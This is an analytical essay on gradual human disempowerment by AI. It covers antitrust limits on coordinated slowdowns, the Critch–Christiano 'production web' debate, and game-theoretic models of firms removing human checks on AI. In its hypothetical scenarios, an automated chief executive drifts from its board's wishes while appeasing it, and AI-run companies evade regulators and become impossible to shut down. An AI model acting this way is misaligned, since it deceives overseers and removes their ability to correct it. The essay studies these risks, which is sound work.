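Lawyers have recently debated whether AI developers can legally agree to slow down together, but not whether firms that use AI can. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of its most capable models until safety research could catch up. A company can pause alone, as OpenAI had already done with some of its training. But *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that regulators or courts could treat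 a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge similarly says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. He thinks the developers would have faced less legal risk if they had proposed shared safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them.

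Regulators have some reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals. Clubic also describes a European case in which car makers worked together on emissions-reducing technology and then agreed not to do better than the legal minimum. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. Those companies were holding back together too, and the public got dirtier air as a result. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether rivals have agreed to give up profit for safety or the reverse.

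David Lawrence, a former policy director at the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe are already lawful under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint work, but the law firm Holland & Knight considers the protection only partial. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration, which gives them greater certainty about whether it is lawful.

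In a 2014 policy statement, the US competition authorities accepted that companies may share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model, but notes that it does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. The authorities withdrew their more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, had issued no replacement after a consultation that closed in May 2026.

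In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026), Koenig reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since the two together could protect them from new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, however, saw no need for a waiver merely to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

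Lehane may be right about discussing safety, but that doesn't settle whether rivals may agree to slow down. If the wholesalers' association warned its members that automatic cancellations could amplify a shock, it would be sharing roughly the kind of technical information that the 2014 statement allows. If the members then promised each other to keep sign-off, that would be much harder to defend under competition law. The law therefore seems to hinder refusal more than recognition. The simplest way to avoid the problem is for the ministry, if it is still able to act, to require sign-off by law, so that the firms don't need to agree on anything.

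### How the ability to refuse wears away

The essay *Disempowerment spirals* describes how a threat can weaken the people who would have to deal with it. A criminal gang taking over a city, for example, intimidates witnesses and corrupts police officers, which makes its next crimes easier and leaves the city less able to respond. The essay divides the ability to respond into reasoning (which includes noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and coordination (getting people to act together).

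The ten thousand firms could lose all three. The first two disappear when the staff who used to sign off orders leave. Coordination suffers if the firms that have removed sign-off grow richer and use their influence in the industry association to oppose any rule that would bring it back.

*Disempowerment spirals* also holds that the point of no return usually comes well before the worst harm, as it does for the ten thousand firms. But its examples, such as cults and HIV, are cases that went badly. Cases in which people noticed a problem early and dealt with it are less likely to come to mind, so we can't tell how often spirals reach that point. The essay says it has no tight argument that most existential risks take this form.

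The essay guesses that the best objection is that humanity was never powerful enough, because it could not see large dangers coming or coordinate against them. The essay considers this a stretch. Chin and colleagues' account makes the objection look stronger, since a species with no central authority has less coordination to lose. Societies also often respond forcefully once they have been hurt, as the United States did with airport security after the September 2001 attacks. To avoid such a response, a spiral has to pass the point of no return before the damage is obvious, and many probably don't.

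Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a more specific sequence for a future in which governments already use artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly human abilities in every area) to allocate resources. Information systems that compete for attention amplify outrage, which makes human deliberation look too slow. Institutions therefore delegate more to AI. Their people lose the skill to make such decisions, then the ability to contest what the AI recommends, and eventually any prospect of regaining it. Sahoo insists that this is a single causal chain, so the conclusion depends on every link holding.

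The step from outrage to impatience with deliberation is plausible, but outrage can also have the opposite effect. A scandal about an automated benefits system may lead people to demand more human checking. People can also become impatient without being outraged. The wholesalers removed sign-off because they were losing orders, so the later steps are relevant to them even if this one fails.

Sahoo argues that institutions which see deliberation as a cost will rationally delegate it to AI. Whether they will depends on what mistakes cost. Tomašev and colleagues note that rigorous monitoring of AI in high-stakes work may be expensive enough to make people the cheaper option. This should give an institution a reason to keep people deliberating when it bears the losses from its own mistakes. The reason is much weaker when the harm falls on everyone or when rivals have already stopped checking.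 For example, a company board might drop its check-ins with an automated chief executive because competing boards have dropped theirs.

There is better evidence that delegation erodes skill, at least in individuals. Chin and colleagues cite experiments in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had an assistant. A study of management consultants, which they also cite, gives a more mixed picture. Consultants who handed most of their thinking to AI gained no new skills, but those who used it selectively got better at their own work. How people delegate seems to matter as well as how much, which Sahoo's model leaves out. In that model, an institution's capacity to contest AI recommendations changes each year according to

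next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused),

where D is the share of allocation decisions made without human deliberation. If an institution delegates everything and its capacity sits idle, it loses 17% a year and has about 6% left after fifteen years. Sahoo takes the two rates from a wide range of studies, some of which look like a poor fit. For instance, a figure on what organisations lose when people change roles comes from a paper whose title is about superintelligence and corporate capitalism.

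Sahoo then says that reduced capacity makes contestation impossible, but "harder" would be safer. A patient who can't perform an operation can still challenge a hospital's decision about it if she can find a second surgeon. Contestation depends on whether any independent expertise survives somewhere, which an average for the whole institution doesn't show. Sahoo has a good reply for cases where none survives, which is that a formal right of appeal can make things worse if the auditors who hear the appeals are also AI systems and almost nobody wins, because the procedure makes the decisions look legitimate.

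The claim that the loss is permanent has the weakest support. Nothing in the equation can make capacity grow, so even an institution that delegates nothing and uses its capacity every day only keeps what it has. Irreversibility is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result. When Sahoo varies the two rates, institutions pass the point of irreversibility after 8 to 50 years. Sahoo treats the common endpoint as a sign of robustness, but with continued delegation, any steady rate of loss will eventually bring capacity below any chosen threshold. Sahoo also reports that a full set of reforms would let capacity recover, but the published equation cannot produce a recovery.

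The historical evidence doesn't fill the gap. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. The paper also puts the 2007 figure at about 86% of all federal spending, which would make the total about $175 billion, but the government spent more than $2 trillion that year. Even if the decline is real, it shows that governments neglected prevention without AI's involvement, not that they couldn't restore it.

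Sahoo's remedies suggest that governments could refuse to delegate even when delegation looks efficient. The remedies include constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and a requirement that people deliberate over certain important decisions, even when this is slow and wasteful. Governments would have to accept these burdens before they lost their expertise. In the ten-thousand-firm case, the ministry could pay a few hundred firms to keep staff who place orders by hand. This would hardly reduce total delegation, but it would delay the point of no return, and the ministry would not need to know where the danger threshold was.

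## Whether coordination failure replaces technical failure

Better alignment would stop the ten thousand firms' systems from hoarding fuel against instructions, but it may not prevent a collapse in which they cancel orders exactly as instructed. If AI systems that truly served their owners would also find a way to avoid such collapses, then people who worry about a gradual loss of control should mostly support ordinary alignment research. If they wouldn't, solving alignment could leave much of the danger. Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano argued about this at length in 2021, and people were still citing their exchange when Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in 2025.

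### The production web

Critch, an AI safety researcher, started the argument with a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Competing technology companies sell software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. Together with factories that can build almost anything from raw materials, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

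At first the public does well, because goods become extremely cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Legal action is also difficult, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, nobody can shut the companies down, because people depend on them too much and their sites are too well defended. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

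Critch then changes the details, but people die out in every variant. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up with the companies, and governments demand regular reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. A much faster variant takes little more than a year. By the end of the twelfth month, automated trading organisations are building 100,000 free houses a day, and they give homeowners cars and yachts so that nobody campaigns against falling house prices.

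Critch's term for what the variants share is "robust agent-agnostic process." The process is robust because it continues when someone disturbs part of it, and agent-agnostic because its outcome depends little on which actor fills which role. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and different people can lead at different times. It can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one member out of it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains it through market structure. To understand such a failure, he would check for monopolies, unions or captured regulators before looking at what a particular firm did.

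In the production web, competitive pressure sustains the process by rewarding faster producers. Critch thinks people could give the individual systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside, or change the competitive pressure by making dealings between firms more cooperative. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary. He also points out that some processes of this kind are good, and endorses a proposal for market-like competition to supply AI regulation.

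The variants support each other less than they seem to, because they all assume that competitive pressure is strong and that firms respond to it efficiently. They show that the order of events may not matter under those conditions. One reader who greatly admired the post doubted that firms would respond so efficiently, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. Every variant also assumes that the companies end up pursuing production for its own sake, which Christiano thought needed explaining.

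### Would a loyal firm ruin its shareholders?

Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would try to maximize production. An aligned firm would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains why it would produce and invest a great deal, but it would still use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. The owner of the refrigerator-parts firm may have no idea how her system negotiates a thousand contracts a day, but if it is aligned, the money still reaches her account and she can buy food with it. Christiano could not find where in Critch's story the money stops reaching owners, or a reason why it would.

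He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening. Any machine that cared about its shareholders would consider people dying a catastrophe, so it would have every reason to ask the shareholders for help. If food and oxygen were running short, aligned systems should work as hard to secure them as they do to secure electricity for factories.

Critch answered that by then, the board has already told the automated chief executive not to wait. At first, the board holds regular check-ins and corrects decisions it dislikes. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them more and more often. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. In Critch's telling, the board replies, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect". All the boards wish the others would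 stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of competition law. Critch described maximizing production as the short-sighted goal left to firms that can't agree on a better one.

Christiano thought this chief executive was plainly misaligned. It keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want, and only constant supervision would stop the drift. He called this a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent, and the sort of thing he would expect if people put existing systems in charge of companies without making progress on alignment.

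Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. The chief executive follows the board's instruction to hurry, but fails to do what the board would want if it saw the consequences. There is also a factual question about whether a company has to give up loyalty to gain speed. A commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different check-ins. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and the trouble comes from boards that can't spare even that much time. If a check-in takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the system was badly misaligned to begin with.

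Christiano also argues that the system can't have been serving the shareholders, because they end up ruined. A commenter in the later discussion of gradual disempowerment objected that this does not follow, because people want incompatible things. A board member may prefer not to think too hard about a risk, or to avoid making trouble. A system that respects those preferences could follow her wishes faithfully and still produce a result she hates. This objection seems right, though it makes "solving alignment" more demanding than following instructions, since somebody has to decide which of her preferences should take priority.

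### What it costs to keep human values

The two also disagreed about how much a firm or country would lose by looking after people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He estimated that if everyone else saved 99% of their income and one person saved 95%, her share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his case.) Taxes usually transfer much more than that from people who save more to people who save less, and war can take property far faster. He thought this kind of competition was too weak to displace human values in any relevant period unless alignment itself required a lot of resources.

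Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but worried about the early years. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a business subculture that cares only about gaining power makes companies more productive, in steps too small to alarm the leaders. The other culture starts to fall behind, so it lets a similar subculture grow. The two subcultures then cooperate with each other more easily than their host cultures do, because they share a simple aim.

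Christiano asked why firms disloyal to their own countries would win. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese rivals would lose money and be driven out of business by competitors. One that sold its methods for as much as it could get would be doing what its own country wanted. Critch suggested that two monopolies inside the web might agree to charge each other less if both gained, but loyal firms could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why disloyal ones would win. Christiano's argument seems stronger here, because two firms that both want to grow are still rivals, and Critch offered no case in which their shared aim outweighed the rivalry.

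Another commenter doubted that governments would let any of this happen. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of more than $40 trillion, in a world economy of about $130 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. The commenter argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that AI advisers would only need to be honest to warn those governments' leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. Critch was less confident, giving at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humans died out, compared with at most about 3% for a world takeover by a single power. He didn't explain how he arrived at either figure.

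In the discussion's best attempt at a counterexample, two countries delegate military decisions to AI systems that sincerely try to serve their leaders but are bad at bargaining. The systems commit themselves to instant retaliation and persuade their leaders, in good faith, that this is the safest strategy. Then something triggers the commitments, and the fighting moves too fast for people to stop it. The commenter who trusted governments replied that an AI system capable enough to be given nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast the danger. That may be true, but the reply relies on the system being competent as well as aligned, and a loyal system with poor judgement could still lead both countries into war.

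### A small error, a million times

Critch insisted that alignment is a matter of degree, and he used arithmetic to warn against rounding "very well aligned" up to "aligned". 1 raised to the millionth power is 1, but 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. He didn't mean this as a model of an economy, but it matters what would have to be true for the calculation to describe one.

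Suppose each decision by an AI system has a 0.9999 chance of being sound. If errors are independent, the chance that a million decisions are all sound is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. On average, 100 of them would be bad. Whether that is a disaster depends on whether a single bad decision is enough to cause one. The owner of the refrigerator-parts business could probably survive 100 bad contracts in a million, especially if she found out about the early ones.

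Errors may also be correlated. If every firm rents the same model, its copies might all make a particular mistake or all avoid it, which would make failures rarer but much larger. In the extreme case, the chance of any failure would be only 1 in 10,000, compared with near certainty if errors were independent, but the failure would consist of a million bad decisions at once.

The calculation fits Critch's story better if 0.9999 is the share of an owner's remaining wishes that survives each handover, for example when one AI system designs its successor. The losses compound this way only if they add to each other and nobody can repair them. If each step shifted the system's aims by 0.0001 in a random direction along a line, the shifts would mostly cancel out. After a million steps, the typical total shift would be about 0.1, compared with 100 if all the shifts went the same way.

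Repairs make a similar difference. If people fully restored the system after every thousand handovers, it would never fall below about 90%, because 0.9999 to the thousandth power is about 0.905. The boards' check-ins are repairs of this kind, so the arithmetic describes Critch's companies reasonably well only after the boards have dropped them. Competitive pressure might also push the errors in the same direction, since each board gives up a little loyalty for a little speed.

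Critch considered the possibility that errors correct themselves, because systems close enough to what people want might tend to move closer. He doubted that this happens over a wide range, or that anyone could define the range without knowing how the system's owners would bargain with others. Christiano was happy to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he still thought the situations in the stories were risky precisely to the extent that the systems were misaligned.

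### Asking aligned AI to solve cooperation

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had a similar first reaction to the production web. The management software was not pursuing its owners' goals, so the scenario looked to her like the ordinary alignment problem with several systems instead of one. But she saw two ways that having many systems could make the problem harder. AI systems that serve different people might produce an outcome that is worse for all of them. Aligned systems might also have to compete with misaligned ones already in use, so making them safe could not make them less capable. She suspected that the strictest form of this requirement was impossible to meet, and that aligned systems would need a significant head start.

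Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, gives an example of loyal systems making trouble for each other. One self-driving car threatens to tailgate another unless it moves aside, expecting the other car's frightened passenger to take the wheel and pull over. The other car suspects a bluff but can't be sure. Each car may be serving its own passenger well. Conitzer argues that intelligent systems with aligned values can still end up in "game-theoretic tragedies", in which everyone acts sensibly given what the others do and everyone ends up worse off.

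Kosoy replied to this kind of worry that people could ask their aligned AI to deal with it. A system that is bad at cooperating may still be good at design, so its owner can have it design a more cooperative successor. The original system would also have a reason to change itself if it saw even a small chance that others would do the same. She concluded that solving alignment might be enough to solve cooperation too, though she wanted more research before anyone relied on this.

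The argument about small chances works best when a firm loses almost nothing by cooperating if its partners don't reciprocate. Suppose the refrigerator-parts owner's system can promise not to cancel an order without her approval, but only when dealing with firms whose systems have verifiably made the same promise. If no one else joins, she loses only the setup cost, say £100. If enough firms join, she avoids a collapse that would cost her £10,000. The promise is then worth making whenever she thinks the chance of success is above 1%. But if a rival can fake the verification, or customers leave while she waits for others to join, she could lose much more than £100, and a small chance of success would no longer justify the promise.

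Kosoy's solution also depends on timing, because AI must be good at designing institutions, and its owners must ask it to design them, before the point of no return. Systems that can place orders faster than people will probably arrive before systems that can negotiate a settlement among ten thousand firms, and the ten thousand firms had only two years. Forethought's *Project Ideas* treats cooperation as a separate area of work partly because AI could dramatically change bargaining. Much of that work would have to happen before the most capable systems exist, because it might be too late afterwards.

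### The same objection to gradual disempowerment

A very similar argument appears in the comments on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, who hold that people could lose their influence even if each AI system does what its designers intend. One sceptic doubted this would happen if alignment were thorough and cheap. The sceptic argued that before adopting a new arrangement, a board or a minister would ask their AI whether it would leave them powerless, and would choose something else if so. Ordinary selfishness would be enough, so nobody would need to cooperate. The sceptic did worry that some people would use AI to seize power from others, but regarded that as a different problem with different remedies.

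One author called this a good objection and agreed that solving alignment might be enough. The author thought the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. If it was easy, people might be fine, but if it was hard, they might recognize the danger and still go ahead.

Another author replied that AI is mostly developed and deployed by companies and governments, not individuals, and that these institutions serve people less faithfully than they appear to. Even a prime minister is constrained by the institution she leads. The author imagined a wise and honest AI that tells its user that people really are losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help. The AI can't advise on such a reform because its overseers are aligned with the government, so it offers some mental health advice instead.

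The joke depends on an ambiguity in the word "aligned", since the system does what its owner wants but fails its user. The sceptic was imagining AI that represents each person, while the author was imagining AI that represents an institution. If only institutions get loyal AI, ordinary people could still lose their influence even after technical alignment is solved. But the authors intended a stronger claim, and confirmed that it covered even personal representatives that are fully aligned.

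The most useful part of the discussion was about whether alignment puts a group at a one-time disadvantage or a permanent one. A reply to the sceptic described two groups competing for power, one that tells its AI to gain as much power as possible and another that adds the condition that people must be sure to stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, it will probably be the one without that condition, and people will no longer control it.

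The sceptic questioned whether only one group would survive, and thought the careful group might need only a single one-month delay to align its AI. Even in a contest with only one winner, that group would not be certain to lose. If it were equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, it would still be ahead after the delay in a third of cases. If its attempt at alignment then worked half the time, it would win in a sixth of cases, compared with half if it had not delayed. That is a serious loss, but the sceptic saw it as a failure of alignment combined with a rival that didn't care about keeping control, rather than as gradual disempowerment.

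If both groups can survive, a one-time delay and a continuing slowdown eventually have very different effects. Suppose both groups double in size every year. A one-month delay leaves the careful group permanently at about 94% of its rival's size. If it instead falls behind by another 1% every month, it will be at about 9% after twenty years. Critch's story requires a continuing slowdown, such as a check-in that delays every decision, while the sceptic's optimism requires methods that delay a group once and can then be used indefinitely. Nobody in either discussion had evidence about which effect future alignment methods would have, and a firm's first few years with an AI system might not reveal it.

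*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects on different grounds. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital, and people own the capital. If AI systems do earn wages, people can quickly make more of them, which may push those wages down to what it costs to run the machines. If the wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. As long as people have most of the money, they decide what culture to pay for. The essay accepts that all this strongly suggests that a few people will become far more powerful than the rest, but not that everyone will lose power to AI.

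This is a good answer to the claim that all human influence would disappear, but it assumes that courts keep enforcing people's property rights and that governments keep taxing on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over these institutions once states no longer need people's work. It also wouldn't help the refrigerator-parts owner much that a human owned the company that replaced hers. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers this a major danger even in worlds that have survived the other threats, including a failure to align superintelligence on the first try, and he knows of no good proposed solution.

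### Replacing and joining

People could solve alignment, coordination, both or neither. Here, solving alignment means that AI systems reliably do what their owners want at little extra cost, and solving coordination means that actors who would all prefer joint restraint can achieve it.

| | Coordination solved | Coordination not solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment solved** | Boards all keep their check-ins, or agree on how to do without them safely. A few people may still hold most of the power. | Disputed. Loyal systems may threaten each other or serve institutions at people's expense. Sceptics expect these systems to warn their owners and arrange a deal, though some people may use them to seize power. |
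| **Alignment not solved** | Developers agree not to build systems above an acceptable level of risk, or everyone watches the systems closely. This gives researchers time, but the watching could fail. | The production web. Boards accept systems that serve them less and less well, because their rivals do too. |

If coordination failure replaces technical failure, solving alignment alone makes little difference, because coordination failure could still cause disaster. If the two failures make each other worse, solving either one would remove much of the danger. As an invented example, suppose the chance of disaster is 40% when people have solved neither problem. Solving alignment alone might reduce it to 35% if one failure replaces the other, while solving either problem alone might reduce it to 5% if they worsen each other.

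A comment on *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano published a week after Critch's post, supports the second pattern. The commenter found the two stories quite similar, although Critch presents his more as a coordination failure and Christiano presents his as an alignment failure. The commenter thought that both failures made both stories much more plausible, and that neither story would remain very plausible if either failure were removed or made much less severe.

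Critch agreed with this comment. Christiano read him as saying that cooperation itself was the problem, which Critch denied. His closest view was that people were failing to cooperate on alignment, and would need to be good at both cooperation and alignment. He emphasised cooperation partly because he thought extra researchers would be most useful there. Companies already want AI that does what they tell it, so they will pay for alignment research, but nobody has the same incentive to work on bargaining between companies. This argument could hold even if misalignment causes most of the harm. Christiano still thought alignment research was the easiest way to make progress, since none of the bad outcomes in Critch's story could occur unless people compromised on alignment.

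The example of the boards shows how technical failure and coordination failure are connected. If check-ins lose a company 20% of its orders, hardly any board will keep them without a binding agreement. If better alignment methods cut the loss to 0.5%, many boards would probably keep them without any agreement, and an agreement would be easier to reach because members would have less to gain by breaking it. A good agreement would in turn let companies use safe methods that still lose them many orders. Progress on either problem therefore reduces how much progress is needed on the other. The exception is a market where any disadvantage, even a 0.5% loss of orders, is fatal.

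At least for the production web, coordination failure is better supported as an addition to technical failure than as a replacement for it. The evidence consists of arguments about invented stories, so it can't show how often each failure would occur. It also remains unclear what would happen if people solved alignment but not coordination. Conitzer's car example shows that loyal systems can harm the people they serve, but not that the harm would be permanent or spread across a whole society. The sceptics have argued only that people would be warned and that those with power would try to keep it.

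Loyal and competent AI would help the ten thousand firms most by letting them recognize the danger. Each owner could ask her system what would happen if the port closed and, if it had enough information about the other firms, learn that the country was approaching the danger threshold. If all the owners got this warning in the second year, they might well ask the ministry for a rule that bound everyone, but by the fourth year the warning would come too late.

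## A model of many small decisions with a shared danger threshold

A warning in the second year would make the ten thousand owners hold back only if doing so was already in each owner's interest or somebody made it in their interest. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can help work out when holding back would be in each owner's interest.

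### Two firms

Suppose two rival firms are each deciding whether to keep a person who checks their AI system's orders. Each earns 3 if both keep the check, but only 2 if both remove it, because unchecked orders cause trouble for both. If only one removes it, that firm can answer customers faster and earns 4, while its rival earns 1. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns 1 more by removing the check, so both remove it and earn 2 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep the check does little good, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

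The game changes if the firms share a warehouse instead of competing for customers, and one unchecked system is enough to disrupt it. A firm that removes its check while the other keeps its own now earns 2 instead of 4, because it suffers from the disruption too. The other earnings stay the same. Each firm then does best by making the same choice it expects the other to make. This is a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In one, both firms keep the check, and in the other, both remove it. A promise to keep the check is useful here, because a firm that believes the other's promise has no reason to break its own.

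### A hundred firms

With more firms, the same situation can be either game, depending on what the firms know. Suppose each of a hundred firms gains 1 by removing the human check. If too many remove it, the system collapses and every firm loses 50, including those that kept the check. Every AI system does what its owner wants, so the collapse would be a pure coordination failure.

Suppose everyone knows that the danger threshold is 60, meaning that the collapse happens if more than 60 firms remove the check. When exactly 60 have removed it, none of them wants to restore it, because that firm would lose the gain of 1. None of the other 40 wants to remove it, because the 61st removal would cause the collapse and leave that firm with 1 − 50 = −49 instead of 0. Stopping at 60 is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

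So is removal by all 100. Each firm then ends at −49, and a firm that restored the check alone would end at −50, because 99 removals are still too many. All the firms prefer the outcome with 60 removals, but a firm will keep the check only if it expects enough others to do so. They also have to settle which 60 remove it.

Now suppose that nobody knows the threshold and it is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. Each removal then adds one percentage point to the chance of a collapse. A firm that removes the check loses 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 on average over the possible thresholds and gains 1, so it comes out 0.5 ahead whatever the others do. All hundred firms therefore remove the check, the collapse is certain, and each ends at −49, whereas each would have had 0 if they had all kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each removal causes the firms an expected total loss of 50,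 but only 0.5 of that falls on the firm responsible.

Less uncertainty can bring back the coordination game. If the threshold is equally likely to be any of the 40 numbers from 41 to 80, each removal after the 41st adds 1/40 to the chance of a collapse. The firm's expected loss from each such removal is 50/40 = 1.25, more than it gains.

| What firms know about the threshold | Expected cost to a firm of its own removal | Number of removals in equilibrium |
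|---|---|---|
| It is 60 | 50 for the 61st, otherwise nothing | 60 or 100 |
| It is between 41 and 80 | 1.25 within that range | 41 or 100 |
| It is between 31 and 90 | 0.83 within that range | 100 |
| It is between 0 and 99 | 0.5 | 100 |

Firms can stop at the lower edge of the range 41 to 80 but not of the range 31 to 90, even though the two have the same average. The first range covers 40 firms and the second covers 60, and the cutoff is 50, which is the loss of 50 divided by the gain of 1. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derive the same rule for countries deciding how far to cut emissions and test it in the laboratory.

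Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less. If the loss were equally likely to be 20 or 80, the average would still be 50, and firms that care only about averages would behave as before. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, similarly finds that uncertainty about the impact of a catastrophe doesn't affect whether treaties can prevent it, while uncertainty about the threshold normally makes coordination collapse. Even a known threshold doesn't help if the loss is too small. If the collapse cost each firm only 0.9, the 61st firm would still gain 0.1 by removing its check, although the collapse would cost the firms 90 in total.

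So whether self-interest supports restraint can depend on how precisely firms know where the danger threshold lies. Many small firms would need to know this very precisely, because the range of possible thresholds has to be narrower than a fixed number of firms, not a fixed share of them. If the ten thousand wholesalers had the same gains and losses as the hundred firms, they would need to locate the threshold within a range of fewer than 50 firms, or half a percent of the total. A forecast that precise is hard to imagine. For a range of 2,000 firms to be narrow enough, each firm's loss would have to be at least 2,000 times its gain, and many firms would go bankrupt long before they lost that much.

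### Size, timing and taxes

Larger firms have more reason to keep their checks. If the threshold can again be anywhere from 0 to 99 and ten of the firms merge, the merged firm has ten times the gain and loss of a single firm. Removing all its checks would gain it 10 but add ten percentage points to the chance of losing 500, an expected loss of 50, so it keeps them. The other 90 firms still remove theirs, so the chance of a collapse falls only to 90%.

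A dominant supplier could do more, but concentrating the decision helps only if whoever makes it also bears the losses. If one company ran the ordering systems of 60 firms and had to pay for their losses, it would keep their checks, and the chance of a collapse would fall to 40%. If it instead earned a fee of 1 for each check it removed and stood to lose only 50 itself, removing all 60 would earn it 60 and cost it 30 in expectation, so it would remove them.

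Being able to reverse a decision helps less than one might expect. Suppose the threshold is known to be 60, and 61 firms have removed the check, but the collapse has not yet begun. Any one of them would choose to restore its check and end at 0 instead of −49. Once 62 have removed it, no firm can prevent the collapse alone, so a firm restores its check only if it expects another to do the same. Reversibility can even encourage the 61st firm to remove its check in the hope that another firm will restore one. If removals were permanent and firms decided one after another, the 61st would keep its check because it would know that nobody could undo its mistake. Firms would probably rush to be among the first 60.

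The timing of the harm can greatly affect how many firms remove their checks. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, firms decide in turn, and the collapse comes as soon as they cross the threshold. Each safe removal then rules out one possible threshold. After 50 safe removals, the next has a 1 in 50 chance of causing the collapse, so the firm's expected loss is 1, equal to its gain. For the removal after that, the expected loss is greater than the gain. The firms therefore stop at about 50 removals unless the collapse comes first, which happens half the time. If the harm comes only when a port closes, as it does for the ten thousand firms, firms learn nothing from safe removals and all hundred remove their checks.

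A tax on removing checks can work even if the threshold is unknown. Each firm makes a net gain of 0.5 by removing its check, so a tax of 0.6 would lead all of them to keep it. But a firm with an unusually large gain of 10 would pay the tax and remove its check, even though this causes an expected loss of 50 across all the firms. A tax of 49.5, equal to the expected harm to the other 99 firms, would stop it and allow only removals worth more than 50. To set this tax, the government would need to estimate the loss and how much each removal adds to the risk. If the threshold were known to be 60, the government could issue 60 permits instead.

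### Harm that rises smoothly

Some harms have no threshold. Suppose there is no collapse, but each removal lowers every firm's payoff by 0.5. A firm then faces the same calculation as when the threshold could be anywhere from 0 to 99, and each of the hundred firms again ends at −49. *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) makes the same comparison for climate change. In its model, gradual warming and a catastrophe with a very uncertain threshold are both prisoner's dilemmas, and countries that follow their own interest do nothing in either case. Research might narrow down a threshold enough to make restraint in each firm's interest, but it can't help in this way when harm rises smoothly and firms already understand it, because there is no threshold to find.

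Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, work out a case of this kind. Firms replace workers with AI, and workers who lose their income buy less from all the firms. An automated task saves the firm an amount s but reduces total spending by ℓ, and each of N equal firms bears only ℓ/N of that. Each further task is also harder to automate, at a rate k. Acting alone, a firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while firms that cooperated would choose (s − ℓ)/k. (Both formulas apply when the result lies between 0 and 1.)

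In the paper's example, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the sector's goods, and 30% of lost wages is replaced. Replacing a worker then saves a firm 70% of the wage and cuts spending on the sector's goods by 35% of the wage. In a market with very many competitors, firms therefore automate twice as much as they would jointly choose, even though they foresee the result perfectly. A monopolist would not over-automate, because it would bear the whole loss of spending.

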